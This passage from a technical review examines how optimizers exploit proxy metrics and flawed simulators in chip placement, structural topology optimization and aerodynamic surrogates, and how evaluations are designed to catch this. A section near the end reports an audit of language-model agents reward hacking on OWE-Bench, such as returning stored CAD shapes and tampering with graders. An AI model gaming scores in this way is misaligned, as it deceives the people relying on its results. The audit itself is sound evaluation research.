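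Both sides therefore accept that the correlation with timing is weak, but disagree about whether a weak proxy is good enough. If proxy cost and total timing were jointly normal, a Kendall correlation of 0.09 would correspond to an r of about 0.14. Choosing the best of eight layouts by proxy cost would then improve timing by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for an exact measure. Google's defence is essentially that a weak proxy still produces some gain. This holds only if the relationship between proxy cost and timing stays the same as the proxy is optimized harder.

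In at least one case it did not. Cheng and colleagues compared six layouts of a larger processor, BlackParrot, in the 45 nm technology:

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | −3,012.8 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | −1,486.5 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1,203.4 |
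| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | −868.0 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | −321.9 |

Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones, minimized the proxy cost directly. It reached the lowest cost and the worst total timing, while the human expert's layout had the highest cost and the best timing. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of layouts, the one with the lower cost had the worse total timing. This reversal did not hold for the same processor in a 12 nm technology, where the layout with the lower cost had the better timing in 8 of 15 pairs, about what chance would produce.

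The full comparison of nine combinations of circuit and technology gave a similar result. Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine, but AlphaChip had better total timing in six, so the method that ranked higher depended on the measure used. On the larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases.

Google's strongest evidence comes from production. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts, respectively, in three generations of Google's AI processors, and that *Nature* upheld the original paper after an investigation. In a blind internal comparison on 20 blocks of such a processor, engineers ranked layouts by final measures alone, and AlphaChip's came first more often than those by human experts or either of two commercial placers. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison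 because the circuits are confidential. Since the ranking did not use the proxy cost, the comparison is evidence only about the finished layouts. Goldie and colleagues add that the chip designers took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip outperformed human experts on the measured results.

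## Surrogate models and simulators as proxies for real physics

A simulation gives a score much closer to the objective than a connectivity check or a wirelength formula does. But a simulation is also a model, and its errors depend on the shape of the design. An optimizer that compares thousands of shapes tends to find those that the errors make look much better than they are. Some errors come from the numerical method, such as finite element analysis on a coarse mesh. Others come from a surrogate model, a fast learned model that predicts the output of a slower simulation.

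### Why optimizers produce checkerboards

Topology optimization on a grid of square elements often produces checkerboard patterns, because a numerical error makes them look much stiffer than they are.

In a four-node square element, the displacements of the corners determine the displacement everywhere inside, and the edges stay straight. Suppose a large sheet is a checkerboard of solid and empty elements, and a load stretches it uniformly. Every node then joins two solid elements at opposite corners. These elements pull on the node with equal and opposite forces, so it is in equilibrium, and each solid element stretches as evenly as it would in a fully solid sheet. Since half of the elements are solid, the computed stiffness is half that of the solid sheet.

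Real squares in this arrangement would touch only at points. A force that passes through a point produces a stress that grows without limit near it, so in theory the corners give way completely and the sheet has no stiffness. If each square is modeled with many elements, the computed stiffness is lower, and it keeps falling toward zero as the elements shrink.

| Sheet with half the material of a solid one | Stiffness relative to the solid sheet |
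|---|---|
| Checkerboard, computed with one element per square | 1/2 |
| Stiffest possible real sheet that is equally stiff in every direction | 1/4 |
| Every element half dense, under the usual cubic rule | 1/8 |
| Checkerboard in reality | 0 |

The value 1/4 is the Hashin–Shtrikman bound, a theoretical limit on the stiffness of mixed materials. Straight strips of material can reach 1/2, but only along their length. An optimizer that minimizes compliance therefore computes four times as much stiffness for a checkerboard as for the same material spread evenly, and twice as much as any real sheet of this kind could have.

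### One-node hinges

A related problem occurs when two solid regions touch only at a corner, which the computer model treats as a perfect hinge. Optimizers especially favor such hinges in compliant mechanisms, which transmit motion by bending instead of through joints. The optimizer searches for a shape whose output moves a long way, and a free hinge allows that without using energy to bend material. *SoRoTop* (2024), which describes a program for designing air-driven soft robots, attributes these connections to deficiencies in finite element analysis with four-sided elements. It adds that real flexible hinges always have some rotational stiffness.

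To manufacture such a mechanism, an engineer has to replace the node with a thin flexible neck. If a neck of thickness t and length l bends through an angle θ, the stress at its surface is

Etθ/(2l)

where E is the stiffness of the material. An aluminium neck 0.5 mm thick and 2 mm long reaches the strength of the usual hardened alloy, about 275 megapascals, at an angle of just under 2 degrees. The hinge in the simulation can turn through any angle without stress. *Topological synthesis of fluidic pressure-actuated robust compliant mechanisms* (2021) accordingly warns that the fabricated mechanism may perform worse than the computed one.

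### Filters and stricter remedies

The usual remedy for checkerboards is a filter, which replaces the density of each element with a weighted average over its surroundings. In the form that *Explicit topology optimization through moving node approach* (2021) gives, the weight falls steadily with distance d and reaches zero at a chosen radius r:

filtered density = Σ w x / Σ w, with w = max(0, r − d)

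Here x is the original density of each element within the radius. With r equal to 1.5 element widths, an element has a weight of 1.5 in its own average, each of its four side neighbours has a weight of 0.5, and each of its four corner neighbours has a weight of about 0.086. In a checkerboard, the solid elements get a filtered density of 0.48 and the empty ones 0.52. Under the cubic rule, this nearly uniform sheet has about an eighth of the solid stiffness instead of half, so the pattern no longer gives the optimizer any advantage.

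Bourdin (2001) proved that the filtered problem has a solution if the filter meets weak smoothness conditions. According to Bruns, the most common variant in the literature smooths the gradients that guide the optimizer instead of the densities, and both approaches have drawbacks.

A filter doesn't necessarily remove a one-node hinge. If two large solid blocks meet at a corner, the same filter gives the two empty elements beside the contact a density of 0.30 and the two solid ones 0.70. The hinge becomes a connection of intermediate density that still bends easily. *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges* (Poulsen, 2002) proposes a single constraint to address both defects. The constraint takes little computation, and its limit is easy to choose because the constrained quantity should ideally be zero.

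*SoRoTop* instead optimizes two versions of each design together. The software applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the filtered densities to get the design intended for manufacture, and a higher cut-off to get a slightly thinner version. It then improves whichever version performs worse. At a cut-off of 0.7, the two solid elements at the hinge just described would disappear because their filtered density is 0.695, and the mechanism would come apart. The optimizer must therefore make the connection thick enough to survive in the thinner version.

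Engineers can also correct the simulation itself, for example by using a mesh of hexagons. Any two elements that touch in such a mesh share a whole side, so checkerboards and one-node hinges cannot form.

### A glider wing outside the surrogate's range

Filters work well because engineers know exactly which patterns four-node elements model inaccurately. A learned surrogate's errors are harder to anticipate. They are usually small for designs similar to its training data but can be large for others. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an optimizer that had to stay near the training data with one that could leave it.

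One study designed the wing of a small glider together with its control movements. Eighteen numbers describe the wing's cross-section, or airfoil. For each candidate shape, a second optimizer finds the best elevator movements for a task such as gliding as far as possible or landing in a short distance. The aerodynamic forces come from NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on results from XFoil, an established airfoil simulation program. NeuralFoil is about a thousand times as fast as XFoil. It also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which drops as the shape or flight condition moves away from the training data.

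Affinita and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.6, but only for flight conditions close to those on the glider's current best flight. Requiring it for every possible condition would have rejected good wings because of low confidence in conditions they never meet. A fixed list of conditions could have missed some that the wings do meet.

For the short landing, removing this limit lowered the predicted cost from 192 to 160, but confidence fell to nearly zero. The cost combines the landing distance with how softly and levelly the glider touches down. The resulting airfoil's thickness was 33% of its length, and its upper surface crossed its lower one, which is impossible in a real wing. XFoil failed to find a solution at 92% of the operating points near the flight path. At the remaining 8%, the model's median error was 13%, and the error at the other points may well be larger. With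 the limit in place, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%. The surrogate was the same in both cases, so this is a Goodhart effect, and the lower predicted cost is not evidence of a better wing.

The wings still improved substantially within the limit, at least according to XFoil. In the gliding task, the average distance rose from 24 m for the initial wings to 60 m. Wings optimized for the highest ratio of lift to drag, a common proxy for gliding ability, glided only 41 m on average, even with the best control movements. Neither this proxy nor two others produced a competitive wing for short landings or perching.

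Some surrogates don't return a confidence estimate. Affinita and colleagues suggest several substitutes, including training a group of networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### Two airfoil tasks in ShapeBench

Requiring high confidence from a surrogate doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, each with a fast surrogate. Two of the tasks use NeuralFoil and require a confidence above 0.90, but the prediction error for the final designs differed greatly between them.

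The single-point task is to maximize the ratio of lift to drag under one flight condition. Without constraints, optimizers reached predicted ratios of 400 to 700 with meaningless shapes. Thin, strongly curved airfoils had higher predicted ratios but lower confidence in the prediction, so improving the score led the optimizers away from the training data.

Fazliani and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty of 500 times the relative violation of each constraint. A design with a predicted ratio of 700 and zero confidence then scores at most 200, while the best permissible designs score about 360. A design with a confidence of 0.81 is 10% below the limit and loses only 50 points. Because the penalty shrinks as a design gets closer to the limit, it can guide the optimizer in correcting small violations, which outright rejection wouldn't do.

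Four optimization methods, followed by the same final refinement, produced nearly identical airfoils with a predicted ratio of about 360. XFoil gave about 327, or 9% less, for all four. Some other designs from the search had errors of up to 18%. By comparison, NeuralFoil's average error in drag is about 0.4% in ordinary flow and 2% after stall, when the flow has separated from the wing. The two kinds of error aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that optimization found shapes whose performance the surrogate overestimated by an unusual amount, even within the confidence limit.

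The multi-point task is to minimize the weighted average drag at six prescribed values of lift. NeuralFoil's predictions for the best designs of the top four methods were within 0.50% of XFoil's results, and both tools gave the same ranking of all five methods.

| | Single-point task | Multi-point task |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 1 | 6 |
| Objective | Highest ratio of lift to drag | Lowest average drag at fixed lift |
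| Reynolds number | 10 million | About 440,000 to 625,000 |
| Required confidence | Above 0.90 | Above 0.90 at all six conditions |
| Difference from XFoil | About 9% | At most 0.50% for the top four methods |

The Reynolds number combines speed, size and the viscosity of the air, and strongly affects how air flows close to the wing's surface.

Several of these differences could explain the better result. An airfoil that has to perform at six conditions can't specialize in one where the surrogate is wrong. The objective also matters, because errors in lift and drag can compound in a ratio. If the surrogate overestimates lift by 3% and underestimates drag by 6.4%, it overestimates the ratio by 10%. In the multi-point task, lift is fixed, so only the error in drag counts. Fazliani and colleagues attribute the larger gap to this compounding and to less reliable predictions near the confidence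 limit. Isolating the effect of the number of conditions would require maximizing the ratio at one condition and at six, with the same range of Reynolds numbers.

NeuralFoil's predictions of the airfoil's turning moment differed from XFoil's by 0.003 to 0.005, enough for a design at the moment limit to violate it in the check. Fazliani and colleagues also tightened the limit from −0.133 to −0.125 during the final refinement to leave a margin for this error.

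### When several operating conditions don't help

Another ShapeBench task shows that testing designs at several operating conditions isn't enough on its own. The task is to optimize a blended wing body, an aircraft whose wings merge into its fuselage, with performance averaged over five values of lift. The original version minimizes a proxy for drag that includes only the friction of air against the surface. Fazliani and colleagues added the drag caused by pressure to make the objective physically more complete. The optimizers then all settled on a stubby aircraft about as wide as it was long, with a predicted drag of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with about 0.027 for the reference design. A real aircraft of this shape would have more drag than that from producing lift alone.

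The more complete objective thus produced a less credible aircraft, apparently because the surrogate's pressure predictions were easier to exploit than its friction predictions. When Fazliani and colleagues ruled out such stubby shapes, the predicted drag roughly doubled but was still implausibly low, and the optimizers pushed a different set of parameters to their limits instead.

The car task went wrong in a similar way. Four optimizers reached a drag coefficient of about 0.065, whereas production cars are typically above 0.2. Thirteen of the 20 shape parameters were at their limits, and the rear of the car had sunk almost to the ground. With narrower limits, even more parameters reached them. All four optimizers used the same surrogate, so their agreement is not evidence that the car is good.

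A surrogate can still lead to real improvements, at least when judged by simulation. In *CANTO*, Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) optimized a simplified car body with a surrogate trained on computational fluid dynamics (CFD) data from detailed flow simulations. They limited lift, required a minimum volume and kept every parameter within the range of the training data. In CFD simulations, the optimized bodies had 4.4% to 20.4% less drag than the best comparable designs from the dataset. The surrogate's predictions were within 2.2% of the CFD results.

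Their car had only six shape parameters, which probably helped. With a lower and an upper limit on each parameter, six parameters define a region with 2⁶, or 64, corners, while 20 define one with more than a million. The dataset behind the 20-parameter car contains 12,000 simulations, so most of the corners must be far from any training example. Keeping each parameter within its usual range therefore protects much less when there are many parameters. The two studies also used different surrogates and constraints, so the number of parameters may not be the whole explanation.

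### Adding training data near the optimum

Engineers can also improve the surrogate where the optimizer uses it. They simulate the design the optimizer recommends, add the result to the training data, retrain the surrogate and optimize again.

The aluminium arm from the first section shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the goal is to find the thinnest arm that bends no more than 1 mm under 2,000 newtons. The surrogate is again the straight line through the deflections at 20 mm and 16 mm thickness (0.42 and 0.82 mm). Each later round uses a new line through the nearest known results above and below the 1 mm limit.

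| Round | Recommended thickness | Predicted deflection | Actual deflection by the beam formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.14 mm | 1.00 mm | 1.18 mm |
| 2 | 15.06 mm | 1.00 mm | 0.98 mm |
| 3 | 14.96 mm | 1.00 mm | 1.00 mm |

The first recommendation breaks the limit by 18%. One more calculation cuts the error to about 2%, and another nearly eliminates it. So few are enough because the line only has to be accurate near the answer, though a wing with 18 parameters would need more. The method also needs a simulator that returns a result for the recommended design, and XFoil mostly failed to return one for the glider wing with crossing surfaces.

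Choosing the initial training data well can have a similar effect. Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, trained four surrogates on different collections of airfoils and used each to maximize the ratio of lift to drag at 85% of the speed of sound. The airfoil could be no thicker than 12% of its length. They then simulated the results. In the last column, R² measures how well predictions matched simulations during the optimization, and 1 would be a perfect match:

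| Training data | Final predicted ratio | Final simulated ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random variations, wide range | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.33 |
| 500 random variations, narrow range | 6.73 | 6.94 | 0.80 |
| 50 existing airfoils | 4.87 | 5.84 | 0.20 |
| 500 airfoils from a diffusion model, within the thickness limit | 8.26 | 7.72 | 0.96 |

The diffusion model had learned only from the 50 existing airfoils, but its surrogate led to the best design. Part of its advantage over those 50 comes from having ten times as many simulated examples. The two sets of random variations are a fairer comparison because they are the same size.

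With the widely varied data, the ratio rose to about 7.5 and then dropped, so stopping earlier would have given a better airfoil. Narrower variation prevented the drop but also kept the optimizer away from the best designs. Only the surrogate with the highest R² overestimated its final design, by 7%, but that design was still the best of the four. A gap between prediction and simulation is therefore a reason to correct the prediction, but the design may still be good.

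### What re-simulation can detect

Researchers found most of the failures above by simulating the finished design again with a slower program. How much such a check can detect depends on how independent that program is of the surrogate. NeuralFoil was trained on data from XFoil, and Leibovici and colleagues used the same CFD setup that had produced their training data. Checking a surrogate against the simulator it was trained on shows where the two differ but can't detect errors they share.

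Affinita and colleagues assume that the forces on the wing depend only on its current angle and speed, but real air takes time to respond when a glider slows abruptly to perch. Recomputing the flight with XFoil's forces keeps that assumption. Wei and colleagues simulated air without viscosity, so their optimizer did not have to account for friction. They caution that their shapes are a test of the method and not finished designs. Checking the shapes with a solver that includes friction would be more informative than running the same program again.

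The total error of a surrogate has two parts:

measured − predicted = (simulated − predicted) + (measured − simulated)

For the single-point airfoil in ShapeBench, the first part of the error is 327 − 360 = −33. The second part is unknown without a wind-tunnel test and could make the total error larger or smaller. For the glider, Affinita and colleagues also approximate NeuralFoil with a polynomial during each flight calculation, which changes the cost by at most 0.39%. The glider has not flown, so the difference between XFoil and a real wing is unmeasured and may be the largest error.

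Chen, Zhang and colleagues built three soft robots and tested them successfully. Those tests are better evidence than any simulation, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't measure how accurate the simulator was.

Testing real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but the test can still be a poor proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm connected transistors on a real circuit board to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was using the circuit board's tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The score rewarded any output that looked stable for two milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer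 measurement, or one in a room shielded from radio waves, would have exposed the problem.

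## Evaluations built to catch proxy failures

A proxy does little harm if a more faithful measurement follows before anyone accepts the design. For a bracket or a small bridge, an evaluator could arrange the measurements in six steps, from cheapest to most expensive:

| Step | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for a valid solid, the right size and a load path | Parts nobody could simulate or build, and broken load paths | Usually under a second | Thin necks, missing braces |
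| 2. Solve for deflection and stress with the evaluator's own software | Frames that fold, parts that bend too far, false claims by the generator | Seconds to hours per design, sometimes a software licence | Errors in the solver's model |
| 3. Apply hard limits on material, stress and buckling | Stiffness gained by adding weight, overloaded necks | Little after the solve, though buckling needs a further calculation | Requirements nobody wrote down |
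| 4. Apply loads the generator has not seen | Designs that suit only the known loads | One more solve per load | Loads the evaluator did not think of |
| 5. Analyse the winners with a second solver | Designs that won because of the first solver's errors | An engineer's time to rebuild the model | Assumptions the two solvers share |
| 6. Build and load a sample | Wrong assumptions about joints, material and manufacture | Days of work and a finished part per test | Rare failures, and fatigue unless the test is long |

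The evaluator should report validity and success separately and count every failed design.

### Cheap checks and an independent solve

A quick check before simulation saves computing time in proportion to the share of designs it rejects. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates and each simulation takes a minute. A load-path check saves 73 hours if it rejects 44% of them, as it could for the largest version of NITO-3D, and about 5 hours if it rejects about 3%, as it could for OAT3D. The check should reject only designs that cannot work. It should not reject a sound bracket because of a loose speck beside it, since the software can delete the speck.

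The next step is to compute deflection and stress with software that the generator can't alter. Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, apply this rule in a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, in which a language model repeatedly revises a working design. Three of the tasks are structural:

- minimize the weight of a flat truss with 45 bars, within limits on stress and displacement;
- minimize the weight of a three-dimensional tower with 284 members, choosing each member from a list of standard sections;
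- minimize the compliance of a beam that fills at most half of the available space.

The evaluator scores each submitted structure by solving it again with its own finite element code, and it ignores any compliance value the candidate reports. The one exception is in the tower task, where part of the check on the evaluation budget relies on the candidate's own report. A false report might gain extra search time, but it could not change the computed weight.

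This solver is independent of the candidate but can still be wrong. If it used plain four-node elements without a filter, it would overrate checkerboards no matter how well the files were protected. In the main experiment, each model also received 100 rounds of feedback from the evaluator that set its final score, giving it many chances to find such an error.

Leaving out the physics solver gives much worse results. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) tested language models on designing concrete buildings to meet seismic and wind codes. In one experiment, a language model decided whether to accept each design based on the brief, the code limits and the design's dimensions, without simulation results. It accepted designs in 49.4% of attempts, and 58% of those designs violated the code. A stronger judge did no better. When a physics solver made the decision on the same problems, 77.8%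 of attempts produced a design that met the limits.

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies simulation-based scoring beyond structural engineering. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, mechanical systems, robotics, control and analog circuits. Software extracts the design from the model's answer, runs a simulation or test suited to the field, and returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. Many different designs can pass. Each task has a reference design that meets every requirement, which shows that the task is possible and that the evaluator accepts at least one good answer.

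The score gives partial credit, so a high average can include designs that fail. The pass rate is a safer guide to whether a bracket is usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, had a 50% pass rate on the 13 structural tasks.

### Hard limits on material and stress

Limits on stress, deflection and weight should decide whether a design is acceptable before any score ranks it, because a weighted sum can let a gain in one quantity make up for a failure in another. Suppose the aluminium arm from the first section earns one point for every gram saved and loses 50 points for every millimetre of excess deflection. The 12 mm arm saves 156 grams compared with the 20 mm arm and loses about 72 points for bending about 1.4 mm too far. It would win by more than 80 points even though it bends almost four times as far as the specification allows. Chi and colleagues avoid this by returning both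 a value for whether the design meets every hard limit and a score that counts only if it does.

Models often violate stated constraints. When Guo and colleagues classified the errors in failed designs, these violations made up 31.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 36.0% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Unstated limits are harder to enforce. Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* that in an open-ended problem, the engineer must first identify which performance measures matter. For instance, changing the material might make vibration important.

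Jiang and colleagues' building-design agent used a search that did not initially enforce a building-code clause requiring a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth. The search tended to enlarge columns before trying a different layout. Thicker columns shorten the clear span between them, so about half of the designs that met the other static limits broke the clause. When the researchers added the clause to the search, the share of designs that met the static limits fell from 91.3% to 61.5%. But the share that passed every check, including the clause and the later seismic and wind tests, rose from 35.6% to 45.4%, and the average amount of concrete fell by 10%.

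Limits alone can't rank the designs that pass. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, give the example of two wiring schedules that pass every code check, although one costs over 20% more to install. An evaluator could rank the acceptable bracket designs by mass.

### Loads that the generator does not know

A design can meet every disclosed limit by adapting closely to the disclosed loads. Suppose the space for the bracket is 60 mm tall and the specification lists only vertical forces. An optimizer could replace the 20 mm thick arm with an upright blade, 60 mm tall and 4 mm thick. The blade would weigh 78 grams instead of 390 and bend about 0.3 mm under a vertical force of 2,000 newtons, but a sideways force of 100 newtons would move its tip by 2.6 mm.

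A test with a sideways load would reveal this. For the test to be fair, the brief should say that the bracket must withstand ordinary knocks from the side, without giving their exact size and position. The generator then has the general strength requirement but cannot tune the shape to one test.

Jiang and colleagues tested finished building designs against recorded earthquakes and wind histories that the agent had never optimized for. With one language model, 91% of designs met the limits used during the search, 61% passed the earthquake test, and 70% passed the wind test. Some of that drop may mean that the later tests were harder. On 59 easier problems, which give a more informative comparison, the agent and searches without a language model each met the original limits in 98.3% of cases, but 72% of the agent's designs passed the wind test, compared with 19% to 31% of those from the searches.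 The agent's designs used 5.7% more concrete than those from an exhaustive search, which may have given them a useful margin.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) withholds the final test cases from the agents in all 26 of its engineering tasks. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. Of the five tasks that concern physical design, two measure simulated performance and three measure how accurately a program reconstructs CAD parts. One of the simulated tasks involves sizing concrete buildings, and the other involves flying an electric aircraft through 34 hidden test flights.

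For these tasks, the researchers scored the same submissions on the cases the agents had received and on the hidden ones. Scores run from 0 for a simple baseline to 100 for an estimate of what is attainable:

| Physical task | Hidden score | Extra points on the provided cases | Rank correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | 24.8 | 3.1 | 0.99 |
| Electric aircraft | 29.1 | 13.2 | 0.94 |
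| CAD from drawings | 21.5 | 19.3 | 0.89 |
| CAD from drawings, with variants | 29.6 | 19.2 | 0.81 |
| CAD from 3D scans | 26.0 | 10.3 | 0.86 |

The last column compares the order of the fourteen models on the provided and hidden cases. Scores on the provided cases overstated performance but mostly put the models in the right order. One exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first on the provided parts in two of the CAD tasks but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts.

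A gap between scores on the provided and hidden cases doesn't prove that an agent tailored its design to the provided ones, since the hidden ones may be harder. Cole and colleagues checked this for the buildings by scoring the best-known designs on both sets. In a comparison with six models, the agents' designs had a larger gap than the best-known ones, but about half of that difference was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. An evaluator of brackets can run the same control with a few human designs.

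Hidden loads stay useful only if the generator gets no feedback from them. Guo and colleagues let models revise their EngDesign answers after seeing the evaluator's scores and logs. After ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 passed almost 60% of the 71 tasks in that experiment. The improvement may be real, but we can't tell how much of it carries over to new conditions without a final test under them.

### A second solver and physical tests

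Selection favours designs that the first solver overrates, so the winners need a second analysis with a different mesh, element type and model of the supports. An evaluator should also run the second analysis on a few designs chosen at random. If the two analyses differ by 2% on the random designs and by 15% on the winners, the search has probably found a weakness in the first solver. If the first solver is a learned surrogate, a confidence limit helps but doesn't replace this comparison.

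Jiang and colleagues used the same physical model for the search and for the held-out tests on buildings, and they list validation with an independent solver as future work.

Physical tests can reveal errors that every simulation shares. Cole and colleagues caution that simulated performance is no substitute for real-world performance. For the bracket, the evaluator would bolt several finished parts to a test frame and measure their deflection as the force increases.

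A small sample cannot rule out a high failure rate. If a fraction p of designs would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen designs all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of passing every test to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. That rate is 63% after three tests, 26% after ten and 10% after thirty. Three successful prototypes therefore show that those three designs work, but they provide little evidence about how often the generator's designs fail.

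The sample should include random designs as well as the winners. It could also include a few designs that the earlier steps rejected, which is the only way to discover that a limit is too strict. A scale model of a bridge is cheaper but can be misleading. A half-size model of the same material has only half the stress from its own weight, so it needs extra weights to match the stress in the real bridge.

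### Scoring deliberately bad designs

Before using a metric, an evaluator can try it on designs whose faults are already known. The table applies this to the bracket. The frame consists of two horizontal plates, each 5 mm thick, joined by a stiff post at the free end and with no diagonal. All four designs are 120 mm long and made of aluminium:

| Test design | One connected solid | Deflection under 2,000 newtons | Mass | Correct result |
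|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid block, 60 by 60 mm | Yes | 0.02 mm | 1,170 g | Reject: over 900 g |
| Thread, 2 by 2 mm | Yes | Breaks | 1 g | Reject: too weak |
| Frame without a diagonal | Yes | At least 3.3 mm | About 280 g | Reject: bends too far |
| Plain arm, 60 by 20 mm | Yes | 0.42 mm | 390 g | Accept |

A connectivity check gives all four designs the same result. Scoring only on stiffness ranks the block first, and scoring only on mass ranks the thread first. Combined limits on mass, stress and deflection give the correct result in each row. The good design matters as much as the bad ones, because a metric that rejects everything would also catch every fault.

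Chen and colleagues, who developed DrawScore, tested shape metrics in a similar way, using controlled samples to confirm how quickly each metric loses sensitivity as an error gets smaller.

Cole and colleagues tested their graders for OWE-Bench before comparing models. They checked that a missing or invalid submission received the lowest score and that the unchanged starting design received the expected baseline. They also told agents to raise the score without doing the intended engineering work, sometimes with access to the grader's source code. These attempts can reveal faults that the evaluator did not think to check for.

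### Correlation among the best designs

The next test is whether the metric ranks ordinary designs correctly. The evaluator generates a varied set of designs, simulates each one, and calculates the rank correlation between the metric and the simulated performance. The evaluator then repeats the calculation using only the designs with the highest metric scores, because an optimizer will choose among those.

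The second correlation will normally be lower even if nothing is wrong. If metric and performance are jointly normal with correlation r, their correlation among the top designs is

r√k / √(1 − r² + r²k)

where k is the variance of the metric among the top designs divided by its variance among all designs. For the top tenth, k is about 0.17, so a correlation of 0.8 drops to 0.48. For the top hundredth, it drops to 0.38. The metric is still useful in both cases. The average performance is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in the top tenth and 2.1 in the top hundredth.

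A correlation far below the expected value is a warning, as is average performance that falls as selection tightens. The test needs a fairly large sample. With 1,000 simulated designs, the top tenth contains 100, so chance alone shifts the correlation within it by about 0.1. Simulating all 1,000 designs at a minute each takes about 17 hours.

Cole and colleagues similarly found that the provided cases were much better for separating strong models from weak ones than for choosing between similar versions of a solution. Across the 21 OWE-Bench tasks that allowed the comparison, the rank correlation between the fourteen models' results on the provided cases and on the hidden cases was 0.96. Among successive versions of a solution within a single run, on the building task and one software task, the correlation averaged 0.63.

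The correlation can also disappear. In an OWE-Bench task on detecting faults in machine bearings, every submission got a perfect score on the provided data, so those scores gave no basis for ranking the submissions. On the hidden machines, the submissions averaged only 33 points.

A random set of designs may not contain the flaw that an optimizer will eventually find, so the evaluator should also optimize designs against the metric for a while and simulate the results.

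### The exploit audit in OWE-Bench

Cole and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which they define as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering, for example by altering the evaluation, recovering hidden answers or using a gap in the checks. They counted an attempt only if the agent acted on it and the agent's commands showed that it was deliberate. They included attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed.

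Language models reviewed all 2,912 trials, and people checked every finding that was counted. The review found attempts in 38 trials (1.3%), excluding 11 borderline cases. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately from the agent's workspace and used its own copy of the checking code.

At least 10 of the 38 attempts were on physical design. All 10 were on the CAD task with variants, where programs returned stored example shapes instead of reconstructing parts from unfamiliar drawings. These attempts make up about 9% of the 112 trials on that task. Cole and colleagues call them the least clear-cut kind of attempt.

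Six of the 10 earned some reward, but the researchers had anticipated the shortcut and set the task's zero point at the score of a copied example. Three of the six therefore scored zero, and the other three scored 3 to 21 points, which the researchers then changed to zero. An evaluator of brackets can do the same by scoring a solid block or a copied reference and giving no credit below that level.

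The audit may have missed some attempts, since people checked only what the language models had flagged. It also might not count a design that benefits from a simulator's error by accident, because its definition requires evidence of purpose. The 1.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often scores overstate performance. The gap between provided and hidden cases, which averaged 13 points on the physical tasks, is more relevant to that question.

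### The case for cheaper and looser evaluation

Simulating every candidate limits how many an engineer can consider. Suppose the engineer has time for 600 simulations. If designs vary normally in quality and the simulation is exact, the best of 600 random designs is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. If the engineer instead scores 60,000 designs with a fast proxy that has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, and simulates the 600 with the highest scores, the best of those is about 4 standard deviations above average. At a hundredth of a second per design, the scoring takes ten minutes.

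This works because the evaluator makes the final choice using the simulation results. If the correlation were −0.5 instead, screening would lower the result to about 1.4 standard deviations, so the evaluator should test the score first. Simulating a few dozen rejected designs would also show whether the screening is discarding good ones.

Access to software can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Of the 101 EngDesign tasks, 34 require specialized programs such as MATLAB or Cadence. Guo and colleagues put the other 67 into an open version that researchers can use without those licences.

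Strict limits can also exclude good designs. Suppose a bracket has a horizontal aluminium bar, 10 by 20 mm, whose free end hangs from a sloping rod 8 mm in diameter, fixed to the wall 60 mm higher. The free end moves 0.46 mm under a load of 2,000 newtons, and the bracket weighs about 83 grams, less than a quarter of the plain arm's weight. A rule that every member must be at least 10 mm thick would reject this bracket. Such a rule protects against thin necks, but the stress in the rod is only about 90 megapascals. Limits on stress and deflection are therefore better grounds for rejection than rules about shape, unless a shape rule reflects a real restriction, such as the smallest feature a machine can make. Even the building-code clause on beam depth is partly a convention, since engineers can build deeper beams with special reinforcement.

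Finally, a published score can become a target. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) defines a visual score with fixed weights: 30% for the silhouette from above, 30% for visible holes, 20% for the distance between holes and edges, and 10% each for proportions and cross-section. At least 60% of the score, and probably 80%, depends on the view from above, which doesn't show a plate's thickness. Halving the thickness of the 20 mm arm would leave those parts unchanged but make the arm bend eight times as far. The paper also checks the main dimensions separately, which could catch the error, but a laboratory that optimized only the visual score would have little protection against it.

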